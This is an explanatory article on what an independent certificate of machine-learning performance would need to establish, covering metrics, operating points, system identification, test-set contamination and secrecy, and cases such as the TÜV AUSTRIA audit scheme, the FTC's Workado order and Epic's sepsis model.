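# Certifying machine-learning systems: what an independent attestation of performance would need to establish

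## What a certificate of performance is and what it must establish

A certificate of performance is a signed statement, from a body independent of both the developer and the buyer, that an identified system reaches a stated level of performance under stated conditions. Developers of machine-learning systems that match faces, flag suspicious scans or sort faulty parts from sound ones usually summarize performance as a number, such as an accuracy or an error rate. Engineers have long used certificates for machines and materials, but certificates for systems that learn from data are much newer, and what a certifier would have to check before signing one is not obvious.

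*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program meant to detect an illness. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill. A program that pronounces every patient healthy is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%, but it finds none of the sick patients. A developer could truthfully report that accuracy, but the buyer needs to know the program's recall, the share of sick patients it detects, which here is zero.

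Even with a better metric, the buyer would still not know where the patients came from, whether the developer had already used their records to build the program, or whether the program now on sale is the one that was tested.

### How a learned system gets its score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "ill" or "healthy". In supervised learning, which most work on certification has addressed so far, developers collect examples with known answers rather than writing the classification rule by hand. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers on these training examples come close to the known ones. To score the program, developers run it on a test set of other examples, which they held back from training, and count how many it classifies correctly.

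The count is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, write that quantity as the expected loss over all the cases the system might meet:

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here f is the classifier, x an input and y the right answer. The term p(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, p(y | x) how likely each answer is for that input, and L is the penalty for a given response. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is simply the probability of an error on the next case. Nobody knows p, so nobody can work out R(f). A tester can only average the penalty over n test cases:

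R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is an unbiased estimate of R(f) if the test cases are independent random draws from the population the system will face in use and were not used to build the system. Much of the difficulty of certification lies in meeting these conditions.

The choice of population alone can change a score substantially. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a scratch detector for painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. A detector that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly will score about 80% if the tester draws parts at random from production, but 50% if the tester draws equal numbers of each colour.

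With conventional software, inspecting the program can sometimes replace counting test results. A programmer writes a function with a goal in mind and, in the ideal case, proves that the code meets it. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, explain why a learned function is different. The training algorithm optimises a technical stand-in for the real goal, over millions or billions of parameters, and a slight change in the starting values can produce a very different model. The model may also fail on an input that lies among three or four others it handles properly.

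A trained model performs too many arithmetic operations for a person to work out from them how it will perform on the next thousand patients. Winter and colleagues nonetheless insist that the model is a "white box", since anyone with access can trace and repeat every operation. Nessler and colleagues compare such models with medicines, whose efficacy researchers measure in randomised studies. They allow for exceptions, such as simple linear models and the special cases in which somebody can write the desired behaviour as a formal specification. Detecting an illness in a scan is not one of those cases, because no one has a formal description of the illness in pixels against which to check the code.

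### Who signs and who measures

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation. This excludes a developer's claim of "industry-leading accuracy", because an outsider could not show it to be fulfilled.

Attestation means issuing a statement that the requirements have been shown to be met, and its name depends on who issues the statement. If the developer does, it is a declaration, or first-party attestation. The same is true if a consultant issues it on the developer's behalf and under its control. A buyer who tests a system before paying for it makes a second-party assessment. The standard has no special term for the resulting statement. It counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties because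 they represent the interests of users. Certification is third-party attestation, in which the signer is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. On these definitions a reported score is at best a declaration, and often not even that, because the developer never said beforehand what score would count as failure.

Accreditation differs from certification in that it applies to the organizations that do the testing or certifying. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular tasks. A buyer who knows only that a laboratory is accredited does not yet know how well any classifier it tested performs.

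The vocabulary also separates measuring from deciding. Testing means determining a characteristic according to a procedure, and review, decision and attestation come afterwards. If a laboratory runs a face matcher on 10,000 pairs of photographs and records 40 errors, it has made a measurement. Somebody must still consider whether these were the right pairs, whether the laboratory followed the procedure and whether 40 errors are few enough. The laboratory may add its opinion on the last point, but that does not make its report a certificate.

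*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) describes how software certification traditionally divides this work. A certification authority writes down the property to certify, the target that should have it and the evidence to collect. An accredited laboratory, acting for the authority, then collects the evidence. Fixing all this beforehand prevents anyone from changing the pass mark after seeing the result.

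ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms a claim about an intended future use. Someone who reruns the developer's code on the developer's data can verify the 99% result. The buyer wants to know how the system will perform on future patients, which calls for validation. Even then, under the standard, a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

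### Certificates that answer other questions

A company can hold an AI certificate that contains no information about how often its system is wrong. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which cover how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and approves changes. TÜV Saarland (2025), a German inspection company, offers a certificate and seal modelled on this standard. The company's flyer lists checks of AI management, transparency, documentation, monitoring, approval processes, data quality and data protection, but does not list an error rate.

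Schweighofer and colleagues found that the accredited schemes available in 2025 concentrated on management practices or on single aspects of correctness and performance. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a US trade-union body, had complained to the government that certifications mostly establish whether development followed promised guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration quotes the complaint in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) and says that an audit should, at the very least, be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations.

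Management certificates still provide indirect evidence of performance, because careful organisations probably build better systems. But a firm could follow every documented procedure and still ship a scratch detector that fails on red parts.

"Certified robustness" is even further from a certificate of performance, since nobody issues a certificate. Researchers use the phrase for a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's answer for a given input x stays the same for every altered input x + δ in which the change δ is no larger than a given distance r. The guarantee doesn't establish that the answer is correct. A program that pronounces everyone healthy is robust because no change to the input will alter its answer. Researchers can choose to count only answers that are both stable and correct, but they still need a test set to find out which are correct.

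A good score is not evidence of robustness. Nessler and colleagues point out that a random test does not predict how a system will fare under attack, because attackers choose inputs that ordinary random sampling would hardly ever produce. Anisetti and colleagues, for example, required a malware detector to catch more than 95% of malicious samples that an attacker had deliberately disguised, and it caught none.

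### The seven things

Nessler and colleagues reduce a valid test to three elements: a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw random cases from, minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks, and a statistical test of those requirements on independently drawn cases. These are the core of any performance certificate, but somebody independent of the product's developer must also tie the result to a particular product and keep the statement true after it is signed. Altogether, an attestation of performance must establish the following.

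1. Which system the tester ran, including every component and setting that affects its output. Otherwise a developer can submit one system and sell another.
2. Which claim the result supports: the task, the metric, the conditions of use and the minimum acceptable level. A vague claim lets the program that calls everyone healthy pass at 99%.
3. That the test data suit the intended use and that neither the system nor its developers had seen them. If they had, the score may reflect memory, and if the data come from the wrong population, it describes somebody else's problem.
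4. That there were enough cases. With too few, a poor system can pass by luck.
5. That the run was sound, with the agreed procedure, the right settings and a correct count. A faulty run yields a number about the fault.
6. That the tester was independent. Without independence, the party that gains most from a high score picks the data, the metric and the run to report.
7. That the statement still holds after the date on it. An update to the system, or a shift in the cases it receives, can leave the buyer with an accurate certificate for something no longer in use.

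A certifier cannot trade these requirements off against one another. For example, a million well-chosen test cases are of no use to the buyer if the laboratory tested last year's version of the system.

### An early scheme and what became of it

Certification of software by testing goes back to the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense issued the security criteria known as the Orange Book. Anisetti and colleagues argue that schemes in this tradition assume that the system being certified has clear, deterministic behaviour and that everyone defines its properties in the same way. They argue that neither assumption holds for machine learning.

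In March 2021, TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and inspection company in Vienna, published a new audit catalogue with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Winter and colleagues describe its roughly 200 requirements, which cover software security, the model and its data, and ethics and data protection. The catalogue applied only to supervised learning and sorted applications into four criticality levels by the worst harm a failure could cause, from none at level 1 to many deaths at level 4. TÜV AUSTRIA offered certification only for levels 1 and 2, where any injury would be limited and temporary.

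The design was strong on several of the seven things. The certificate covered a fixed model, and any update needed recertification. Auditors had to judge whether the minimum performance requirements made sense, a check the illness detector would have failed. The developer had to keep a representative test set entirely out of development and test the system on it only afterwards. From level 2, the developer also had to run a field test on entirely new data. A certificate lasted three years, with a monitoring audit every year and after major changes.

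The certification was weakest on independence. Auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and inspected records such as test reports and measurement results, but the published requirements did not oblige them to measure the system themselves. The catalogue required an independent party to supervise the field test only from level 3 upwards, and nobody could yet certify those levels. Auditors also checked for faulty separation of training and test data, but the paper calls this check qualitative because such faults are hard to spot in large datasets. A certificate therefore attested that the developer had tested properly. That is worth having, but the buyer still relies on a score that the developer reported and the auditors checked carefully.

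The group later put more weight on measurement. By 2023, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms were arguing that a test set means little unless it is drawn at random after the model has been trained. Schweighofer and colleagues report that TÜV AUSTRIA has since audited several systems in production and revised the catalogue based on what its auditors found. Some test sets were too small to support a confident conclusion, and developers had done some statistical tests incorrectly or left them out. Under the revised scheme, a system is presumed to fall short of its minimum requirement until there is enough evidence to reject that presumption. A developer who claims 99.5% accuracy in detecting defects must support that figure with a statistical test.

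The same paper states that the scheme is "not part of an accredited conformity assessment scheme" and does not count as the official assessment that the EU's AI Act requires of some systems. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a certificate can still be called one without accreditation. But no accreditation body has vouched for the certifier's competence to issue it, so the buyer has to judge that alone.

The scheme is still on the market. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*, an undated product page, limits certification to supervised learning. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture that TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners founded in 2023, has since extended the offer to systems built on generative models, according to pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*, a release of December 2026. In September, the company had told businesses in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) that they need not wait for Europe's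 unfinished standards before seeking certification. Research also continues in Johannes Kepler University Linz's *Zertifizierung von Deep Learning (TÜV III)*, a contract project with TÜV AUSTRIA that runs until February 2027.

In July 2026, for example, TRUSTIFAI and TÜV AUSTRIA completed an inspection, a step short of certification, of a system that estimates sediment wear in hydroelectric turbines from sound picked up by sensors on the casing. According to APA-OTS's *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (2026), the inspectors assessed technical performance, the definition of the application, data quality, governance and human oversight. The public announcement does not include an error rate, the number of test cases or a pass mark.

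## Writing down the claim and the system it covers

Before anyone runs a test, the developer and the certifier have to agree on a written claim that the test could prove wrong. "95% accurate" is too vague because it leaves open what the system does, on which cases, at what setting and after how many tries, so a developer could reconcile it with almost any result.

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, acted against such a claim by Workado, a company that advertised its detector of machine-written text as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained only for academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing content. Its accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text was about 53%. The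 FTC's final order bars the company from advertising the detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

Even the 53% is hard to interpret. The legal analysis gives it as the rate on AI-generated text, which would make it the share of machine-written text that the detector caught. The FTC's press release gives it as the accuracy on "general-purpose content" and compares the product to a coin toss. If the legal analysis is right, that comparison is fair only if the detector also flagged about half of all human writing, and neither document gives that false-alarm rate. A detector that caught 53% of machine-written texts and almost never flagged human writing would be far better than a coin toss.

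### Task, population and conditions

The task has to be narrow enough that two people scoring the same output would agree on whether it was right. Test designers often skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 53.4% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed came with a justification for treating them as valid measures of something important. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) argues that if nobody has defined what "reasoning" covers, it is difficult to tell a faulty measurement from a disagreement about the concept. In NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an international network of government AI institutes advises outside testers to define the skill in operational terms, list the aspects that the test excludes, and measure separate skills separately.

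The population needs the same care. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) works through the example of a program that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft lands itself. The authors start with the conditions in which the detector will operate, such as location, weather, time of day and runway type, and the proportion they expect of each. Without those proportions the error rate has no single value, as with the scratch detector and its blue and red parts. They also set the requirement per approach, so the detector may fail to find the runway in at most one approach in 10,000. A camera takes many images during an approach, so an error rate per image would be a different number.

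Accuracy claims about question-answering systems can also be ambiguous. A language model that answers 475 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly is 95% accurate on those 500. The claim that it would answer 95% of similar questions correctly is stronger and less certain. Future Ethics, summarizing a 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists confusing the two claims as one of three common faults in benchmark evaluations.

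### Accuracy, prevalence and the operating point

Accuracy mixes two kinds of error that usually have different costs. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the positive cases (sensitivity is another name for recall), and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of the negative cases alone. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the mix of cases. But the share of its alarms that are right, known as precision, depends on the prevalence π, the share of cases that are positive:

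precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

If half the cases are positive, this gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If one case in a hundred is positive, it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, for the same detector. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the detector finds 90 of the ill patients and raises 990 false alarms. Its accuracy in this group is still 90%, which is lower than the 99% a program would score by labelling every patient healthy.

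A claim should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately, and include precision only alongside the prevalence in the test set. A developer who tests on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can truthfully report that 90% of alarms were right and still badly mislead a clinic where the disease is rare. Sensitivity can also change from place to place. If all the sick patients in the test were severely ill, the detector will probably miss a larger share of mild cases.

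Which error matters more depends on the decision the score will inform, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks authors to state that decision in advance. In NAAIMES's example of a hiring tool, one firm may want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates, while another may want high precision to filter out weak ones.

Most detectors can be adjusted to suit either firm, because they produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. If a higher threshold lowers the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 70% and raises its specificity from 90% to 99%, then among the same 10,000 patients it finds 70 of the sick and raises 99 false alarms, so about 41% of its alarms are correct. A buyer would get different performance at each threshold, even though the model's weights are identical, so the claim has to specify the threshold, or operating point, and give both error rates there. For a face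 matcher these are the false accept rate, the share of wrong identity claims that it accepts, and the false reject rate, the share of true claims that it rejects. Both are needed, because a matcher that rejects everybody has a false accept rate of zero.

Some popular metrics combine results over many thresholds, which makes them convenient for comparing models but poor for certifying one. Durand and colleagues discard any detection with a confidence below 0.7. They report average precision, one such metric, of 0.89 for locating the runway and 0.99 for its corners. Their estimate of the failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the permitted 10⁻⁴. They had stopped the estimation early to illustrate what an applicant should do after missing a target, so this estimate is not a final assessment of their detector. Still, the average precision scores could not show whether it met the requirement.

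### Attempts, computing and missing answers

Systems that generate answers can try a question more than once. A common metric, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of success on every attempt at every question, and the attempts are independent. With five attempts, it solves 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%, of the questions. If the tester instead requires at least three of the five attempts to be right, the same model scores 41%. A developer could honestly publish any of these three figures, depending on how many attempts the test allows and how many must be right.

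The 95% is a fair description if the user can easily pick out the right answer, for example with a proof checker or software tests. A patient who receives five diagnoses can't do this. The claim should therefore state the number of attempts, who or what chooses among them, and how much computation the model may use on each. Computation matters because, as NAAIMES notes, a higher reasoning effort generally improves results and costs more.

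The claim also needs to specify how unanswered cases are counted. A scan reader may reject an image as too blurred, and a language model may refuse a question or reply in a format that the scoring program cannot read. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 right, it is 95% accurate on the cases it answered and 76% accurate on all of them. A developer who can choose between these figures after the test can raise the score by making the system decline more cases. For the runway detector, a discarded detection counts as a failure because it leaves the aircraft without a runway position. Where a human takes over the unanswered cases, the claim can give the share answered and the accuracy on that share, with a minimum for each.

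### What identifies the system

The target of evaluation is the exact system under test. To fix it, a certifier has to record at least the following:

- the model's weights, with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one number in it
- the code that prepares inputs and processes outputs, with the versions of all the software it relies on, and the hardware
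- the decision threshold or, for a language model, the settings that control randomness, answer length and reasoning effort
- the full text of any standing prompt, and whether safeguards were on
- the tools the model may use, such as web search, and the harness, the software that poses the tasks, supplies tools and memory, and collects the answers, and which can shift a score on its own

Durand and colleagues argue that a certifier doesn't need the training logs or the training data, because the model's architecture, settings and weights, together with the certification dataset, are enough to rebuild the model and check that it passes. That seems right for a certificate of performance, provided somebody also confirms, as they require, that no test images were used in development. They insist on measuring the version that will fly. Converting a model for an aircraft's computer can round its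 weights and change what it detects, so the hash in the certificate should be the converted file's.

Current documentation standards require less. The draft NIST AI 300-1 (2026) requires model documentation to contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one described, but its default template only recommends a version identifier and makes a cryptographic signature optional. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, has objected that NIST's documentation guidance omits how models interact with user interfaces and third-party components, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The objection is strong for certification because buyers use whole systems, and a hash of the weights would not reveal that someone had changed the threshold.

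Many models are available only through an online service, so the tester doesn't have the weights. The tester can still specify the prompt, the tools, the harness, the settings sent with each request, the provider, the most specific model name available, and the test dates. A dated model name is better than a general one because the provider may later switch the general name to a newer model. The tester should also keep every input and output.

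A tester who uses a model through a provider's service cannot see what the provider is running. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them has rounded the weights to save memory or allows shorter inputs. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers can vary with how the provider batches requests. A tester can repeat a fixed set of questions at the start and end of the test to catch a large change, and can ask the provider for a signed statement of which weights it served. The certificate should label that statement as a declaration by an interested party. Without further proof of what was running, the certificate can cover only the service as it responded between two dates.

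### What published scores leave out

Published scores rarely come with this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers language-model results from leaderboards, papers and developers' reports. By June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Results are usually reported as a model, a benchmark and a score, but the tool places each score within five levels: the family of related benchmarks, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of it used, and the metric. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced-math part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported in the Artificial Analysis index. The tool also flags missing settings and thin documentation, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and marks scores that differ between reporters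 or set-ups.

For MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test, 4,975 of 5,079 reported results (98%) lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For tests of this kind, the tool looks for only two settings, the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum length of the answer. A result that has both may still lack the prompt. The 98% describes only what is in the database and could overstate how careless the testing was, because some evaluators may have recorded settings that never reached it. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the required settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

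The same records show how loosely people name models. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, one organization reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two scores may come from different weights. The tool's name-matching is designed to merge copies of a model that differ only in file format or in the rounding of their weights. This helps someone browsing a hundred thousand results, but a certifier has to keep such copies separate.

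### Wording the scope

A certificate's scope statement defines what the signature covers. NIST's draft has suitable fields for known limitations, out-of-scope uses, and the scope and access conditions of third-party tests. Most are optional, but according to the draft, a certification scheme can require a recommended field.

The statement must list the conditions the laboratory did not test separately from those in which the system failed. Durand and colleagues suggest that an applicant whose detector misses its performance target could switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well enough. Narrowing a claim like this is legitimate if the aircraft enforces the limit. But a buyer who reads "not tested beyond two miles" may assume the detector would probably work farther out, when the applicant knows it does not.

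Workado's "98 percent" can serve as the vague claim to rewrite. With an invented product and invented figures, a testable version could run as follows:

> At a threshold of 0.80, Detector D 4.1 flags at least 90% of unedited English marketing texts of 300 to 1,500 words written by the five listed language models. It flags at most 2% of English marketing texts of the same length written by people. It processes each text once, and a text without a verdict counts as an error.

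A detector that just met both limits would be right in about 92% of its accusations if one text in five were machine-written, and in about 31% if one in a hundred were. The scope statement around the claim could then read:

| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Detector D 4.1, comprising the weights and program files whose hashes appear in the annex, at a threshold of 0.80 |
| Claim | The three sentences above, with the five language models and their versions |
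| Evidence | The source and number of texts of each kind, the number of errors of each kind, the statistical confidence and the test dates |
| Access | The laboratory ran the files on its own computers, and the developer never saw the texts |
| Tested and failed | Texts under 300 words, of which the detector caught 61% of the machine-written ones |
| Not tested | Other languages; academic, legal and literary writing; texts that a person or program reworded; other language models; differences between groups of writers, such as native and non-native speakers |
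| Not covered | Any other version or threshold, and any larger product that contains the detector |

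## Choosing test data the developer has not seen

To test the claim about Detector D, a certifier needs a few thousand marketing texts and must know for certain which ones people wrote. The texts could come from a public benchmark, a collection the tester keeps secret (a sequestered test set), material that appeared after the detector's training ended, or the files of the company that wants to buy the detector.

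| Source of cases | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | The system does well on these exact cases, and anyone can repeat the test | Whether the system learned the answers in training |
| Sequestered test set | The system did not memorise the answers, provided the secret held | Whether the cases and their labels are any good, since outsiders cannot look |
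| Fresh cases | The system copes with cases that did not exist during its training | Whether the new cases are as hard as the old ones, and whether close copies already existed |
| Buyer's own cases | The system works at this site, in this period | How it works anywhere else |

A tester can combine these approaches. For a single buyer, the best evidence is the system's performance on a secret set of cases collected from the buyer's own setting after the developer has frozen it. This set is expensive because someone has to establish the right answer for every case.

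### Contamination and how testers look for it

Contamination is the presence of test material in a system's training data. A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. Language models are especially prone to contamination because developers train them on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

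Copied questions are the most obvious form of contamination, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also covers secret questions based on documents the model has read, and questions that ask the model to predict discoveries published before its training ended. New questions can also follow such a familiar pattern that the model can answer them without the reasoning they are meant to test. Whether this matters depends on the claim being certified. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about clinical guidelines benefits if the model has read them, but a test on events the model has read about doesn't show a buyer whether it can forecast new ones.

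A tester with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test, but this search misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* cites an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions. Most testers cannot search at all, because most developers of frontier models do not publish their training data, even if they release the weights (*Test of Time*, 2025).

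Outsiders can look for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on the test data. One method is to give the model a few items from a benchmark and let it continue the text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with 20 benchmarks and four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Some of the models wrote out further test questions, complete with options and answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test that uses the order of the items. A model that was not trained on the benchmark file should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, so a clearly higher probability is statistical evidence of exposure. This test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many online services do not provide.

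Such methods can reveal exposure but cannot rule it out. A model may fail to recite a question and still have learned the answer from a paraphrase or translation. It may also have memorised an item without using it, so exposure alone does not show how much contamination raised the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes marking every leaked item wrong and leaving the total number of questions unchanged. If a model answered 475 of 500 questions correctly and 40 of those had leaked, its score would fall from 95% to 87%. This is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the 40 anyway, and it does not correct for undetected leaks.

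### Scores on old and fresh questions

A tester can avoid much of this by using questions that did not exist when training ended. Comparing scores on old and new questions also roughly shows how inflated the old score was. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had a language model turn each old problem into a small program with a template for the wording, a generator of new numbers and names, and a routine that computes the answer. Given the original numbers, the program had to produce the original answer. Each of the 16 models then answered every original problem and every new variant five times.

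| Benchmark | Original problems | Mean score on originals | Mean score on fresh variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, much less circulated) | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, in circulation for longer) | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

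All 16 models did worse on fresh versions of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Familiarity with the old problems is the best explanation for most of the drop. The same procedure left scores on Beyond-AIME almost unchanged, although its problems are at least as hard, and the AIME drop was twice as large for 2024 as for 2025, despite edits of similar size. Greater difficulty may explain some of the drop, because new numbers can make a problem harder. Expert auditors accepted all the AIME and Beyond-AIME variants, but they checked that each kept the original computation, not that it was equally difficult. The paper's 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points also understates the uncertainty about the size of the drop, because it reflects differences among the 16 models but not how the result might change with another 30 problems.

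In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found much the same by testing models on real competitions soon after they took place. They compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models scored higher than expected on the 2024 test, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40%. Even the 2025 test was not entirely new, since eight of its 30 problems were already online in a similar form, though most of these were easy.

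According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), contamination usually does not change how models rank. This is somewhat reassuring for a buyer who only wants the best of several models, although in Cheng and colleagues' comparison one model, GLM-4.6, fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. It does not help a certifier, because a certificate states a level of performance, and a level that is 14 points too high is wrong even if the models are ranked correctly.

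### Keeping a test set secret

Developers can train on test questions once they are public, so a tester who wants to reuse questions has to keep them secret. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, runs its leaderboard on 500 questions that it never publishes and keeps another 672 in reserve in case those leak. It also has a public set, and a model that does far better on that set than on the secret one has probably trained on the public questions.

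That inference works only if the two parts are equally hard. *GIM* (2026), a general test of language models, compared its 615 public and 205 private questions across 47 model configurations and found that the two parts gave closely matching estimates of ability. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 secret ones. The public questions are apparently harder, so a model could gain a few points by training on them and still not score higher on them than on the secret ones.

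A test set is hard to keep secret if the model runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. After the first run, the test set stays secret only if the developer keeps no copy, and the tester usually has to take the developer's word for that.

### Whether the cases resemble the buyer's

A secret test set can still contain the wrong cases. A test set is representative if each kind of case appears in it as often as it will in use. The simplest way to approximate this is to draw cases at random from the buyer's recent records. If some kinds of case are rare, the tester can draw extra examples of them and weight the results to correct for this. For example, if the tester tries the scratch detector on equal numbers of blue and red parts, weighting the blue result by 0.8 and the red result by 0.2 restores the correct 80%.

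An average may hide a group for whom the system works badly. If 90% of patients belong to one group, a system that is right for 97% of them and 77% of the rest is 95% accurate overall. The certifier therefore has to decide in advance which groups to report accuracy for separately, and collect enough cases from each.

The answers recorded in the test set, called labels, can also be wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A perfect system then scores 97%, and one that is truly 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or about 92.3%. Random label errors lower a good system's score, but label errors that the system has learned to reproduce raise it. A system can learn such errors when the developer and the tester take their labels from the same kind of flawed record.

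Experts can estimate the error rate by relabelling a random sample without seeing the recorded answers. Cheng and colleagues' auditors did this for 209 generated variants and accepted every label, which puts the error rate for new variants below 1.4% with 95% confidence.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known medical case involved both a new population and different labels. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

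In 2021 researchers tested the model on close to 40,000 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by detecting sepsis that doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. The drop from Epic's figures therefore reflects both a new hospital and a harder prediction task, and the comparison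 does not show how much each contributed.

Later studies confirmed that the model often performed poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the model's results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The review covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with over 2.3 million patients. Epic's index of patient deterioration did about as well as Epic had reported (0.79 against 0.80), and its readmission model did slightly worse (0.70 against 0.73). The end-of-life index (0.76 against 0.89) and the model for predicting missed appointments (0.62 against 0.77) fell much further short. Some of the studies covered only special groups, such as cancer patients, so Epic's figures were not always meant for the patients studied. But every pooled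 tool's performance varied so much between sites that another hospital could not reliably predict its own results from either Epic's figure or the reviewers' average.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on live predictions for 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which ran silently in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

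A certifier could not attest to the new figure as it stands, however. The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and 74% to 87% of the patients flagged at thresholds set this way did not have sepsis. On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Each site had also adjusted the model beforehand, so the study covered four different targets of evaluation and did not test the model as shipped.

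The study's labels were also imperfect, because its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics and so missed patients whom nobody treated. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group with unexpectedly poor results, but one site had only seven sepsis cases in the "other" race category, too few to detect anything except a complete failure.

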